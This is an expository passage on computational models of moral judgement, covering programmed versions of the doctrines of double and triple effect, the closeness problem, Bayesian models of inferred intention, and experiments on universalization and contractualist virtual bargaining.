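The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to explain why it might be permissible to turn the trolley in Loop. She distinguishes acting in order that something will happen from acting because it will happen. The bystander in Loop turns the trolley only because it will hit the man, since the turn would otherwise be pointless, but he need not turn it in order to hit him. The doctrine forbids acting in order to cause harm, but it can allow acting because harm will occur, even if saving the five depends on that harm.

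Pereira and Saptawijaya programmed the doctrines of double and triple effect. Their double-effect test forbids Loop because the five would die if the trolley did not hit the man. For triple effect, they also ask whether the man would have escaped being hit if nobody had pushed him onto the track. In Loop he was already there, so the answer is no and the program allows turning the trolley. In a variant called Loop-Push, the side track is empty until the agent pushes a man onto it, so the answer is yes and both doctrines forbid the plan.

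This test checks how the man got onto the track, whereas Kamm's distinction concerns the agent's reasons. A bystander in Loop who turned the trolley in order to hit the man would violate the doctrine of triple effect, but the program would still allow the turn.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their version of double effect includes triple effect. They seem to treat triple effect as double effect without the condition about means. But in their program, Switch and Footbridge differ only on that condition. Dropping it would allow Loop, as Kamm wanted, but also pushing the man in Footbridge.

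The table compares the programs' verdicts. An asterisk marks a verdict that follows from the published definitions, although the researchers do not report running the case.

| Program | Switch | Footbridge | Loop | Man-in-Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | allows | forbids | forbids* | allows* |
| Pereira and Saptawijaya, double effect | allows* | forbids* | forbids | allows* |
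| Pereira and Saptawijaya, triple effect | allows* | forbids* | allows | allows* |
| Berreby and colleagues | allows | forbids | forbids* | forbids* |
| HERA | allows | forbids* | forbids* | allows* |
| Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel | allows | forbids | allows* | allows* |

HERA's asterisked verdicts assume that the programmer uses a single variable for the collision and the death.

### The closeness problem

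That assumption matters because an agent might say he intended only the collision, not the death. Foot raised this difficulty about the man stuck in the cave. Philosophers call it the closeness problem, because the question is how close a harm must be to what someone intends to count as intended too. A terror bomber might likewise say he only needed the enemy to believe the civilians were dead.

In a program, the answer can depend on how many variables the programmer uses. Here are two ways to write Footbridge for HERA:

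```
ONE VARIABLE FOR THE HARM

man is hit and dies   if  agent pushes him
five die              if  man is not hit and does not die

TWO VARIABLES

man is hit            if  agent pushes him
man dies              if  man is hit
five die              if  man is not hit
```

In the first version, switching off the harm kills the five, so the harm is a means and HERA forbids the push. In the second, suppose that the death has a utility of −1 but the collision and the push are neutral. Switching off the death leaves the collision in place and the five still live, so the death is a side effect. The agent intends only to save the five, and the total utility is still 4, so HERA allows the push.

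The agent has the same excuse under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rough definition. He would still push the man if he knew the man would survive the collision, so he intends the collision but not the death.

One solution is to count the collision as a harm, as Mikhail does with battery. Pereira and Saptawijaya do this in the Loop case, where the harm they test is the man being hit. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel avoid the question by using a single fact, "dead on track", for both the man's death and his position in front of the trolley.

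Counting contact as a harm can make the doctrine too strict. Suppose someone has to shove a stranger aside to reach the emergency brake, and the stranger gets a bruise. If the shove has even a slightly negative utility, HERA forbids it, however many lives braking would save, because no bad effect may be a means to a good one.

The deletion test avoids the problem in Footbridge, because removing the man removes both the collision and the death. But it has the opposite problem in Foot's cave. If we delete every statement about the man stuck in the entrance, the entrance is open and the explorers can walk out. The test, like Foot's explorers, therefore classes his death as a side effect, and the program could allow them to blow him up. The test cannot distinguish someone who is in the way from someone whose death is a side effect of removing an obstacle.

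Recent work on the logic of intention makes the agent's excuse easier to express. In many standard logics, someone who intends one thing must also intend anything equivalent to it. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) rejects this. It describes people who intend one thing but not another that they know is equivalent. This may better describe how people form intentions, but it means an agent could intend the collision without intending the death, even if he knew that one never happens without the other. The doctrine would then need a separate rule about which unintended harms are close enough to count.

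### What did the programmers supply?

Researchers do much of the moral reasoning before the programs run. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote in a duty to save the two people on the main track, and the program derives the agent's intention from that duty. They would prefer the agent to derive the duty from more basic premises, but point out that experimenters also tell participants to save the people on the track. They do not describe a matching duty towards the third person, so the program has no conflict of duties to resolve.

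Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel gave pushing a utility of −1 and pulling the lever a utility of 0. Their program forbids pushing in Footbridge both because pushing is bad in itself and because the death is a means. The first reason comes solely from the number the researchers chose.

An earlier program by Pereira and Saptawijaya had a rule that labelled the death in the push case as intentional killing. Berreby and colleagues objected that this built the answer into the program, and that each new case would need a new label. Their program derives from the events whether a harm is a means to an end, but they still had to specify which events are bad and what a collision does to a train.

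Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel acknowledge that people have to build HERA's causal models by hand. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) adds that a robot using HERA cannot revise these models when it gets new information or enters a new environment.

Checking an existing AI system against the doctrine raises a similar difficulty. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that the checker needs to know the system's intentions and which acts are forbidden to it. They imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person, one of which has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, but the two behave identically, so a checker that observes only their behaviour cannot tell which one complies.

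A program's correct verdicts are weak evidence that people reason in the same way, since a one-line program for the contact rule would also get Switch and Footbridge right. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, researchers tend to test these programs on moral dilemmas because experiments with robots are expensive and difficult. The steps inside a program also need not resemble human thought. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's prover took 0.49 seconds to establish that the death in Switch was not a means and 0.055 seconds to reject Footbridge, but they do not offer these times as predictions about people.

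Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite the experiments by Cushman, Hauser and their colleagues as evidence that people use the doctrine. Those experiments are a reason to write the program, but running it provides no further evidence that people use the doctrine. Pereira and Saptawijaya are more modest, saying that they only show that counterfactuals can express both doctrines and do not defend either.

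Cases on which the programs disagree would be more informative. The deletion test classes the death in Foot's cave as a side effect. A counterfactual test that treats blowing the man up as a single harm classes it as a means, because the exit would stay blocked if he were not blown up. Researchers could ask people whether the explorers may use the dynamite, and compare the answers with those for a case where the blast opens a different exit and kills a man standing nearby. The results would favour the deletion test if people judged the two cases alike, and the counterfactual test if they judged Foot's case more harshly.

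## Can a model of inferred intention predict people's verdicts?

The programs described so far require the agent's values or intentions as input. Someone who hears that a stranger threw a switch isn't given these and must infer from the act whether he meant to save five people or to kill one. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) models how an observer infers intention and how that inference affects the observer's verdict. Instead of "forbidden" or "permissible", the model returns a number between 0 and 1, which can be compared with the percentage of people who approve.

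### Influence diagrams and intended effects

An influence diagram shows how an agent's choices lead to events and how much the agent values the results. Here are simplified diagrams for Switch and Loop:

```
SWITCH

throw the switch?                   CHOICE
└─ which track?                     EVENT
   ├─ five hit? ── five killed?     EVENTS    value: +5 if they live
   └─ man hit? ─── man killed?      EVENTS    value: −1 if he dies

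LOOP

throw the switch?                   CHOICE
└─ which track?                     EVENT
   └─ man hit?                      EVENT
      ├─ five hit? ── five killed?  EVENTS    value: +5 if they live
      └─ man killed?                EVENT     value: −1 if he dies
```

The model assumes that the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value, and that taking any action slightly lowers a plan's value. In both cases the agent throws the switch, because he values five lives more than one.

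To find out whether the agent intends an effect, we remove it from the diagram and work out the best plan again. If the plan changes, the agent intends the effect; otherwise, it is a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition of intention uses much the same idea.

| What we remove | Switch: does he still throw? | Loop: does he still throw? |
|---|---|---|
| The danger to the five | no, so he intends to save them | no, so he intends to save them |
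| The collision with the man | yes, so it is a side effect | no, so he intends it |
| The man's death | yes, so it is a side effect | yes, so it is a side effect |

In Loop, throwing the switch would achieve nothing without the collision, so even the small effort of acting would deter the agent. He intends to hit the man but not to kill him, which leaves the closeness problem unsolved. In Man-in-Front, the collision is a side effect.

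The full definition involves removing sets of effects as well as single ones. Suppose the diagram for Switch lists each of the five people separately. Removing any one of them leaves four, and the agent still throws the switch, so testing them one at a time would imply that he does not intend to save anybody. The definition therefore uses the smallest sets whose removal changes the plan. Any four of the five form such a set, because without them throwing the switch would save one person and kill another, and he would not do it.

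The test also separates what people intend from what they want. *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) discusses Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to hit the pedestrian, because given what he believed, he would have preferred to miss.

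Intentions can also cover later steps in a plan. In a case that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the side-side track, a trolley is heading for one person. A switch would send it towards five others, but a second switch could then divert it onto an empty track. Throwing the first switch looks terrible on its own but is harmless if the agent intends to throw the second one too, and the model infers that he does.

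### Inferring a stranger's intentions

An observer can infer intention from the act using Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 bystanders want the people on the side track dead.

In Switch, suppose 90 of the 100 hostile bystanders throw the switch and so do 810 of the other 900. Of the 900 people who throw it, 90 are hostile, so the probability that someone who throws it intends harm is 90/900, or 0.1. The probability was also 0.1 before the person acted, so throwing the switch gives no evidence about whether they intend harm.

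Suppose the main track now has one person on it and the side track has five. If 90 of the hostile bystanders still throw the switch but only 60 of the others do, perhaps because they misjudge the situation, the probability that someone who throws the switch intends harm is now 90/150, or 0.6.

The model considers the agent's intentions I, desires D and norms N together, given an action A:

P(I, D, N | A) = P(D, N) × P(I | D, N) × P(A | I) / P(A)

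P(D, N) is what the observer believes about people before seeing the act. A norm here is a view about how much different people's lives count, such as "value all lives equally" or "value loved ones more". The program generates random agents, works out what each would do, and keeps those who would have acted as the real agent did. The share of these who intend harm is its estimate of the probability that the real agent intended harm.

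Norms matter because they can explain an act that otherwise looks malicious. Someone who kills two strangers to save one stranger seems to want the two dead. If the one he saves is his brother, there is a more innocent explanation.

### From intentions to permissibility

The model combines the probability of an intention to harm, P, with the number of lives saved minus the number lost, L:

permissibility = 0.8 × s(7 × (0.3 − P)) + 0.2 × s(0.3 × L)

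where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Intention therefore gets four times the weight of the lives. The table works out two cases, using the invented probabilities above.

| Illustrative case | Five saved, one killed | One saved, five killed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed P | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Intention part | s(1.4) = 0.80 | s(−2.1) = 0.11 |
| Lives part | s(1.2) = 0.77 | s(−1.2) = 0.23 |
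| Permissibility | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model with the published finding that people judge Loop less permissible than Switch, rather than collecting their own verdicts on Loop. They suggested that the intention to hit the man accounts for the difference. This explanation fits the direction of the difference, but the formula does not easily account for its size. If only an intention to kill counts as harmful, Loop is as permissible as Switch, but if an intention to hit the man counts, P is close to 1 and permissibility falls to about 0.16. In the large replication by Klein and colleagues, 53 per cent of people allowed Loop. The formula matches that figure only if observers put P at about 0.3.

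Footbridge is a related problem for the formula, which gives it the same score as Loop. The agent intends the collision in both cases, the balance of lives is the same, and nothing in the formula represents force or contact. Only 17 per cent of people in the replication allowed the push in Footbridge.

### The 2015 experiment

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online and showed them 11 track layouts, in each of which an agent named Hank threw the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, and at least one track held a single person. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order to save those on the main track. They also used a slider to say whether Hank more likely believed that all lives count equally or that only loved ones' lives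 count.

People approved more when Hank saved more lives and killed fewer. When the number of people saved was the same, they disapproved more of killing his brother than of killing a stranger. They also approved less of saving his brother as the number of victims grew. In every layout, they were more willing to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill.

The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at R = 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This version used five adjustable numbers:

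- a probability of 0.05 that the agent wants the people on a particular track dead
- a probability of 0.1 that he wants as many people dead as possible
- a probability of 0.55 that he values loved ones more
- a brother's worth of 30 strangers to an agent who does value loved ones more
- a weight of 0.8 for intention in the permissibility formula

A version with only three of these, the second, third and fourth, reached R = 0.95. The constants inside s are further choices.

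These results show that a few assumptions about a stranger's wishes can reproduce people's average answers about intentions, norms and permissibility. But a high correlation over 11 layouts is fairly easy to achieve, because the layouts range from saving five people while one dies to saving one while five die. Any rule that favours saving more people would get much of their order right. Averages also cannot show whether any individual participant reasons as the model does.

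The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. The same people judged permissibility and then intention, and moral disapproval makes people more likely to call an outcome intended. Some may have attributed a bad intention to Hank because they already disapproved of him.

Most importantly for the doctrine of double effect, every layout was a version of Switch. Nobody's body stopped the trolley, so Hank could intend a death only if he wanted it for its own sake. The experiment therefore tests whether people's verdicts follow their suspicions about an agent's motives, not whether people object to using harm as a means.

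### The presumption of good intention

The model's starting assumption about strangers is favourable, and Mikhail's moral grammar likewise includes a presumption that agents aim at the good effects of their acts. *Presumed Innocent?* (Levine, Mikhail and Leslie, 2018) tested whether people share this presumption. One group of adults read a version of Switch that did not mention the agent's aim, a second read that he wanted to save the five, and a third read that he wanted to kill the one. Everyone then said whether throwing the switch was permissible and chose between two reasons for it, "to save the five men" and "to kill the one man".

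When the story did not mention the agent's aim, 59 of 60 people said that he acted to save the five. They might reasonably have inferred this from the numbers, since someone who liked killing could have let all five die. Levine and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the agent saved one man and killed five. Even then, 54 of 57 people said that he acted to save the one, but only 30 per cent thought the act permissible.

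These answers provide a rough test of the 2015 formula, which was built without them. The fourth column below uses the share of people who chose "to kill" as P.

| Story | Aim stated in the story | Chose "to kill" | Formula | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five saved, one killed | none | 2% | 86% | 72% |
| Five saved, one killed | to save | 2% | 86% | 78% |
| Five saved, one killed | to kill | 67% | 21% | 49% |
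| One saved, five killed | none | 5% | 73% | 30% |
| One saved, five killed | to save | 2% | 75% | 35% |
| One saved, five killed | to kill | 82% | 7% | 18% |

The formula's prediction is far off when a well-meaning agent kills five to save one, apparently because it gives too little weight to the lives at stake. But the error may instead come from how people's views of the agent's intention were measured. They had to choose one of two reasons, so someone who suspected malice but thought it less likely than not would still have chosen "to save". If people in the fourth row put the probability of malice at about 0.4 on average, the formula would come close to the observed 30 per cent.

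The result in the third row is harder to dismiss. Half of these people thought throwing the switch was permissible in a story where the agent wanted to kill the man, but Mikhail's model classifies that act as forbidden. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act can be permissible even if someone does it for bad reasons, and many participants may agree.

A third experiment tested children aged three to six. A girl called Sally puts up a gate that stops a squirrel from eating five children's cookies but sends it to eat another child's cookie. When the story did not mention Sally's aim, 66 per cent of the children said she had not made the one child sad on purpose. The figure was 60 per cent when she wanted to protect the five cookies and 14 per cent when she wanted the squirrel to eat the one child's cookie. The presumption therefore seems to appear early, although the children agreed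 with one another much less than the adults did.

It also seems to conflict with the philosopher Joshua Knobe's 2003 finding that people tend to call a bad side effect intentional. Levine and colleagues reply that the agent in stories like Knobe's says he does not care about the harm, which is evidence about his attitude. They add that the effect is weaker when researchers ask about the agent's "intention" than when they ask whether he acted "intentionally".

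### More tracks, risks and motives

Kleiman-Weiner tested a revised model in three larger studies, with 202, 198 and 245 participants. The studies covered 58 dilemmas, including some in which the agent left the switch alone.

The first study extended the 2015 experiment. The second used the side-side track and varied the probability that the second switch was broken. If that probability was 40 per cent and there were five people on the first side track, throwing the first switch led to two expected deaths instead of one certain death. People disapproved more as the expected deaths rose. They generally judged leaving a switch alone more leniently than throwing it, but strongly condemned an agent who did nothing when the second switch was sure to work and nobody needed to die.

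In the third study, the agent owned the train company, and some tracks also held equipment worth more than 20 million dollars. When he saved one man and the equipment by killing five people, participants mostly inferred that he wanted only to save the equipment, not to save the man or kill the five. The equipment's presence generally lowered approval, but only slightly.

The revised formula simplifies to

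permissibility = P(help) × (1 − P(harm)) / (1 + G)

where P(help) is the probability of an intention to help, P(harm) is the probability of an intention to harm, and G is how much worse the expected result is than the best available one. The parts multiply, so saving many lives no longer makes up for a bad intention. Killing five to save one has a G of 4, which limits permissibility to 0.2 however good the agent's intentions are.

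This improves the prediction for the fourth row of the table above, where the revised formula gives about 18 per cent, much closer to the observed 30 per cent than the original formula's 73. But it worsens the prediction for the third row, giving 11 per cent where 49 per cent of people approved.

Across all three studies, the model's predictions correlated with 288 average answers at R = 0.95. Kleiman-Weiner also repeatedly fitted the model to a random half of the data and tested it on the other half, where it reached R = 0.94 with four adjustable parameters. A rival model that simply weighted features such as the number of people on each track needed 96 parameters and reached only 0.71.

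This is much better evidence than the original fit. The rival model could not connect answers about intention with answers about permissibility, and that connection evidently helps predict the held-out answers. But those answers came from the same families of stories, so the test does not show how the model would do on a new kind of dilemma. None of the three studies included Loop, Man-in-Front or Footbridge.

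### Judging animated scenes

Written stories usually tell people what the agent knows and what will happen. In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) instead used short animations from which people had to work out both. Each clip shows an agent, a patient and a fireball. The fireball burns the patient but not the agent, and only the agent can see it.

The moral dynamics model uses effort as evidence of desire. An agent who crosses the whole screen to push the patient into the fireball probably wants the patient burned more than one who only gives a slight nudge. Sosa and colleagues measure effort as the force the agent uses to bring about the harm, so running in circles beforehand does not count. The published model also includes a measure of how far the agent's action caused the outcome.

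In one experiment, 46 people watched 11 pairs of clips and said which agent was worse. They chose the agent who made more effort in 79 per cent of comparisons, although in one pair only 26 per cent of people chose that agent. In another experiment, 42 people rated the agent's effort in 17 clips and 41 others judged the agent morally. Predictions based on effort ratings and causal role had a correlation of 0.91 with the average moral judgements.

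Effort is correlated with visible features, such as how far the agent moves and whether he touches the patient. A rival account holds that people judge directly from these features. A model using eight of them predicted the moral judgements about as well, though it needed nine adjustable numbers instead of three. It was also the best model for 18 of the 41 people, compared with 11 for effort alone and 9 for effort and causal role together. The experiment therefore does not show whether people infer a desire to harm or respond to what they see.

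More recently, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg separated intention from effort in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*. A red figure tries to reach a star before time runs out, while a blue figure moves boxes to help or hinder it. Moving a box can take the same effort whether it clears the path or blocks it. One group of participants judged what the blue figure intended, another judged whether red would have succeeded without blue, and a third judged how responsible blue was for the result.

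In the first experiment, intention judgements alone predicted responsibility with a correlation of 0.90, which rose to 0.93 when Wu and colleagues added judgements about what would have happened without blue. In a second experiment, where blue could pretend to help, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.92. Responsibility differs from permissibility, because someone can be fully responsible for an acceptable act. But the results suggest that a model of moral judgement needs to include the difference an agent made as well as what he intended.

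The combined model was the best predictor for only 14 of the 50 people who judged responsibility in the second experiment. For the others, either intention alone or the difference blue made was a better predictor. In a third experiment, participants who watched blue block red's path in two successive rounds disagreed more about what blue intended than participants who saw only one round. This fits poorly with the idea of a Bayesian observer, who would normally grow surer of a bad intention after seeing it twice.

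## How do people judge when a rule may be broken?

Stealing is wrong, but it might be all right to take a napkin from a café to stop a nosebleed. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use this example in *When it is not out of line to get out of line* to point out that people accept unwritten exceptions to rules, often in situations they have never met before.

Such exceptions are difficult to handle for any model that consists of a list of rules. Mikhail's moral grammar includes a few legal defences, and Munneke and Szymanik's default logic allows excuses, but somebody still has to specify these exceptions. Adding more of them to the list covers more cases, but not the ones nobody foresaw.

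The psychologist Sydney Levine and her collaborators have looked for procedures people could use to work out when a rule has exceptions. Someone might imagine what would happen if everyone felt free to break the rule in the same way, or what the people affected would say if there were time to ask them.

### What if everyone did that?

Many people feel obliged to vote, although a single vote almost never changes the result of a national election and not voting is usually legal. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) propose that people judge acts like not voting by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, a process called universalization.

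The words "felt free" matter because the judgement depends on how many people would do the act if they thought it was allowed. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but that doesn't make dentistry wrong, since everyone is already free to become a dentist and few people want to.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on threshold problems, in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. Suppose a new fishing hook lets people catch far more fish. A lake can support seven people using the hook, but with more than seven the fish die out. The model gives the probability that someone will find it acceptable for one person, John, to use the hook:

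P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here n is the number of people who want to use the hook, and U(n) is how well things would go for everyone if they all used it. The number τ sets how strongly the difference in outcomes affects the verdict, and β sets how lenient people are when there is no difference. For example, U could be 0 if the fish survive and −1 if they die out, with invented values of 3 for τ and −1 for β.

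| People who want the hook | U(0) − U(n) | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12 |

The second row applies even if John is the only person who will ever use the hook. A model based only on the actual effects of his act would compare a lake with no hooks to a lake with one. The fish survive either way, so the model would give 0.73 in both rows.

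In one experiment, about 600 people read a story in which 20 holidaymakers are at a lake. One of them, John, is considering using a fishing hook that would harm the fish population if many people used it. He asks all the others whether they want to use it. In one version, none of them does. In another, they would all like to, but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so his using it will do no damage. Even so, 76 per cent of participants found it acceptable for him to use it when nobody else was interested, but only 44 per cent did when everyone was.

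Participants might have inferred a norm against the hook from everyone else's restraint. Levine and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the other holidaymakers always wanted to use the hook but declined out of loyalty to traditional fishing. They varied whether too many hooks would wipe out the fish. When the fish were at risk, 51 per cent of people allowed John to use his hook, compared with 93 per cent when they were not. The norm was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference.

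A rule against free-riding might explain why people judge John's act wrong, though. He can use the hook safely only because the others don't, and people may resent him for profiting from their restraint. When Levine and colleagues asked a separate group why his act was wrong, 86 per cent accepted the reason "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad", but 56 per cent also accepted that it was unfair.

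A third experiment partly separates these explanations. John now runs tour boats and can raise his profits with a new motor oil, which would kill the fish if everyone on the lake used it. He doesn't need fish, so he gains nothing when fishermen who want the oil refrain from using it, although he does allow himself something they deny themselves. Approval was still lower when the fishermen wanted the oil (42 per cent) than when they had no interest in it (71 per cent).

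This result also suggests that when people ask what would happen if everyone did the same, they consider the effect on everyone who uses the lake, not just whether John could still get what he wants. On some readings of Kant, an act is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone did it. Using the hook would fail this test, because there would be no fish left to catch, but John's motor oil would still work if everyone used it.

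Most individuals did not universalize, however. Levine and colleagues showed 350 people six versions of the hook story with different numbers of interested holidaymakers. Of these people, 55 per cent judged John's act acceptable every time and 18 per cent judged it unacceptable every time. The researchers fitted the formula only to the remaining 27 per cent, who changed their answer as the number changed. The good fit is not very surprising, because this group was chosen for its varying answers. More impressively, the group's approval dropped mainly around the point where the fish would start to suffer, whether that was at four to seven hooks or at ten to thirteen, and the same values of τ and β worked for both.

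People readily recognise universalization as a reason, unlike the means principle. When participants read about wrongs such as overfishing, they accepted "if everyone did that" as a convincing explanation in 77 per cent of responses. But they also accepted it in 52 per cent of responses to acts such as hitting someone, which would be wrong even if nobody else did them. The fact that people recognise a reason is therefore weak evidence that it produced their verdict, as McHugh and colleagues argued about the incest story.

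The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg believed that people learn to universalize only as adults, and usually only after studying philosophy. Levine and colleagues told children aged 4 to 11 about Jimmy, who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to say this was okay if no other child wanted a rock than if all the others wanted one but had left the path alone. The researchers found no sign that the difference grew with age. But they based this comparison on the first story each child heard. Of the 180 children who judged both versions, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite direction. Some young children may universalize, but this experiment can't show that many do.

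### Leaving the queue

In the fishing stories, participants read exactly how many hooks would ruin the lake, but in everyday life people have to work out such limits themselves. Kwon and colleagues tested whether they can, using short animations of eight characters queuing for water. In each of 39 maps, one character leaves the queue and heads straight for a water source. Some maps have plenty of open water, and others have a single well at the end of a narrow path. One group of 49 people rated how acceptable it was for the character to leave the queue.

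The researchers used a simulation to measure how well things would go if everyone felt free to leave. Each simulated character takes the shortest route to the water, treats the others as obstacles and replans after every step. On an open map they all get their water quickly, but on a narrow path they block one another and everyone loses time. The simulation's results correlated strongly (0.84) with the answers of a separate group of 50 people who were asked what would happen if everyone felt free to leave.

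Kwon and colleagues then predicted the moral ratings from this measure and four measures of how the one queue-jumper actually affected the group. They removed each measure in turn to see how much less accurate the predictions became.

| Measures in the model | Correlation with average moral ratings |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.89 |
| Without the result if everyone left | 0.84 |
| Without total time saved or lost | 0.85 |
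| Without places lost in the finishing order | 0.83 |
| Without time lost by those who were delayed | 0.88 |
| Without the gap between first and last to finish | 0.87 |

When people judge whether someone may leave a queue, they give about as much weight to what would happen if everyone did it as to what happens when one person does. In one map, a character slips onto a narrow path that two others have already entered. This saves time for the group as a whole and delays the others only slightly, but people still judged it wrong, apparently because the path would jam if everybody tried it. The researchers fitted and tested the model on the same 39 maps, so its accuracy on new maps is unknown.

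None of the participants thought that leaving the queue was always wrong. When Kwon and colleagues analysed each participant separately, they found that what would happen if everyone left helped predict the ratings of 64 per cent of them, compared with the 27 per cent whose answers varied in the fishing study. The studies used different methods, which may explain some of the gap, but people may also universalize more readily about queues, where they have seen what happens when everyone pushes forward.

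Even when the map stayed the same, people's estimates of what would happen if everyone left varied with the queue-jumper's success. The outcome they saw seems to have influenced the outcome they imagined, so the two kinds of reasoning are less separate than in the model.

### Would the owner agree?

Universalization suits acts that many people might want to do, but it is less helpful for a strange request that will never come up again. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) studies one such request, in which a rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the house blue. The ordinary rule is that only the owner may alter a property. But if the offer is a million dollars, the neighbour might be delighted to have a blue house and a share of the money.

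The researchers propose that people decide by virtual bargaining, imagining what those affected would agree to if they could talk it over. The idea belongs to contractualism, a family of moral theories that base right and wrong on what people would agree to. On this account, breaking the rule is acceptable if Hank and his neighbour would have made a deal.

In the first study, each of 360 participants saw either one offer ($100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million) or a threat to kill Hank's son if Hank refused. They judged ten kinds of damage, from painting the neighbour's mailbox to demolishing his house, and said how much Hank should pay the neighbour for each. Another 100 people said how much they would have to be paid to allow the same damage to their own property.

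The model compares the offer with the amount that would satisfy nine out of ten owners. Suppose, using invented figures, that nine out of ten people would let someone paint their mailbox for $500. An offer of $1,000 would leave Hank enough to pay his neighbour and keep some of the money, but $100 would be too little to pay the neighbour, so there would be no deal.

People were more willing to accept the damage when the offer was larger, and less willing when the damage was more serious. A strict rule about property predicts neither effect. A more flexible rule, under which worse damage is a worse violation, predicts the effect of the damage but not of the offer, because the amount the stranger pays doesn't change the damage to the neighbour's windows.

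Both effects would also be expected if people were adding up costs and benefits, so the researchers had to look at where people thought the money should go. Many participants said that Hank should give his neighbour exactly half. Others chose an amount close to what owners had demanded for that kind of damage, and when the offer was too small to cover the damage, many said he should hand over all of it. These are plausible terms for a deal, whereas simply doing the most good would mean giving the money to whoever needs it most.

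In a second study's scenario, Hank picks a stranger named Steve from the phone book and can earn a million dollars by painting Steve's house. He has also read about Carol, whose house someone painted by mistake. Of 163 participants, 42 per cent said the best thing was to accept and pay only Steve, and another 42 per cent said Hank should refuse. About 10 per cent wanted to pay both Steve and Carol, 2 per cent wanted to give the money to charity, and nobody wanted to pay only Carol. If Hank were paying to help anyone with unwanted paint, Carol would have as good a claim as Steve.

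| Account | Does a larger offer raise approval? | Does worse damage lower approval? | Who should get the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict property rule | No | No | No prediction |
| Flexible property rule | No | Yes | No prediction |
| Best overall result | Yes | Yes | Whoever would benefit most |
| Hank's concern for others | Yes | Yes | Steve and Carol equally |
| Virtual bargaining | Yes | Yes | Steve |
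| Observed result | Yes | Yes | Mostly Steve |

The list of rival explanations omits a fairly obvious one, that someone might have two ordinary rules, to pay for any damage you cause and to share a windfall with anyone whose property produced it. Those rules would also favour Steve over Carol and would produce both the payments for damage and the even splits, without any imagined conversation. Levine and colleagues acknowledge another rival explanation, that Hank pays to prevent the owner's anger.

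The results of their last study are harder to explain with the two ordinary rules. Some participants read that Hank's neighbour was a reasonable man who would probably agree to have his house painted. Others read that he was unreasonable and would probably refuse, even if the deal left him better off. A first attempt with 145 people gave an unclear result. In a repeat with 582, people were clearly more likely to favour painting the house and sharing the money when the neighbour was reasonable. The damage and the windfall were the same in both versions, so the neighbour's likely answer made the difference. People could still respond this way without simulating any bargaining, because a rule against doing things to people that they would refuse would have the same effect.

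These models also fail to describe many of the participants. About 60 per cent of those in the first study rejected every request they saw, including trivial ones. They may have been applying the property rule, or they may have imagined bargaining with an unreasonable neighbour who would be furious. Levine and colleagues suggest telling such people that the neighbour would be happy with compensation but is out of town. This should make those who were imagining a bargain more permissive, but not those who were following the rule.

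### Bargains with real stakes

People might answer more generously when the money is hypothetical, but *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reviews experiments in which people had something to lose. In one, players could release extra lottery tickets by destroying another player's ticket without permission. They could refuse, or they could destroy the ticket and then keep the extra tickets, donate tickets of higher value to a third player, or split the extra tickets with the destroyed ticket's owner. A majority thought that destroying the ticket and splitting the extra ones was morally best, and many players made choices that the other player would probably have accepted.

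In real negotiations, the person who can more easily walk away gets better terms. If moral judgement imitates bargaining, it should favour that person too. Le Pargneux and Cushman tested this prediction with 12 stories in which one of two people has to do something unpleasant for both to benefit, such as two colleagues sharing a taxi and deciding who gets dropped off first. Across five experiments, people thought it more appropriate for the person with the stronger bargaining position to ask the other to do the unpleasant thing, or to refuse to do it himself, which a simple ideal of fairness would not predict.

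Le Pargneux distinguishes two meanings of "virtual bargaining". Someone might imagine a series of offers and replies, or just see that an even split would suit everyone and act on that. The experiments support the second, but it is unclear whether people ever do the first when making these judgements. A model of imagined negotiation could therefore fit people's answers even if they don't imagine negotiating.

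### Rules as shortcuts

Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, argue that people have rules, even if they can work out what others would agree to, because bargaining is slow. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time and mental effort. On their theory, everyone affected would ideally negotiate over each case, and the various ways in which people judge right and wrong are approximations to this that take less time and effort.

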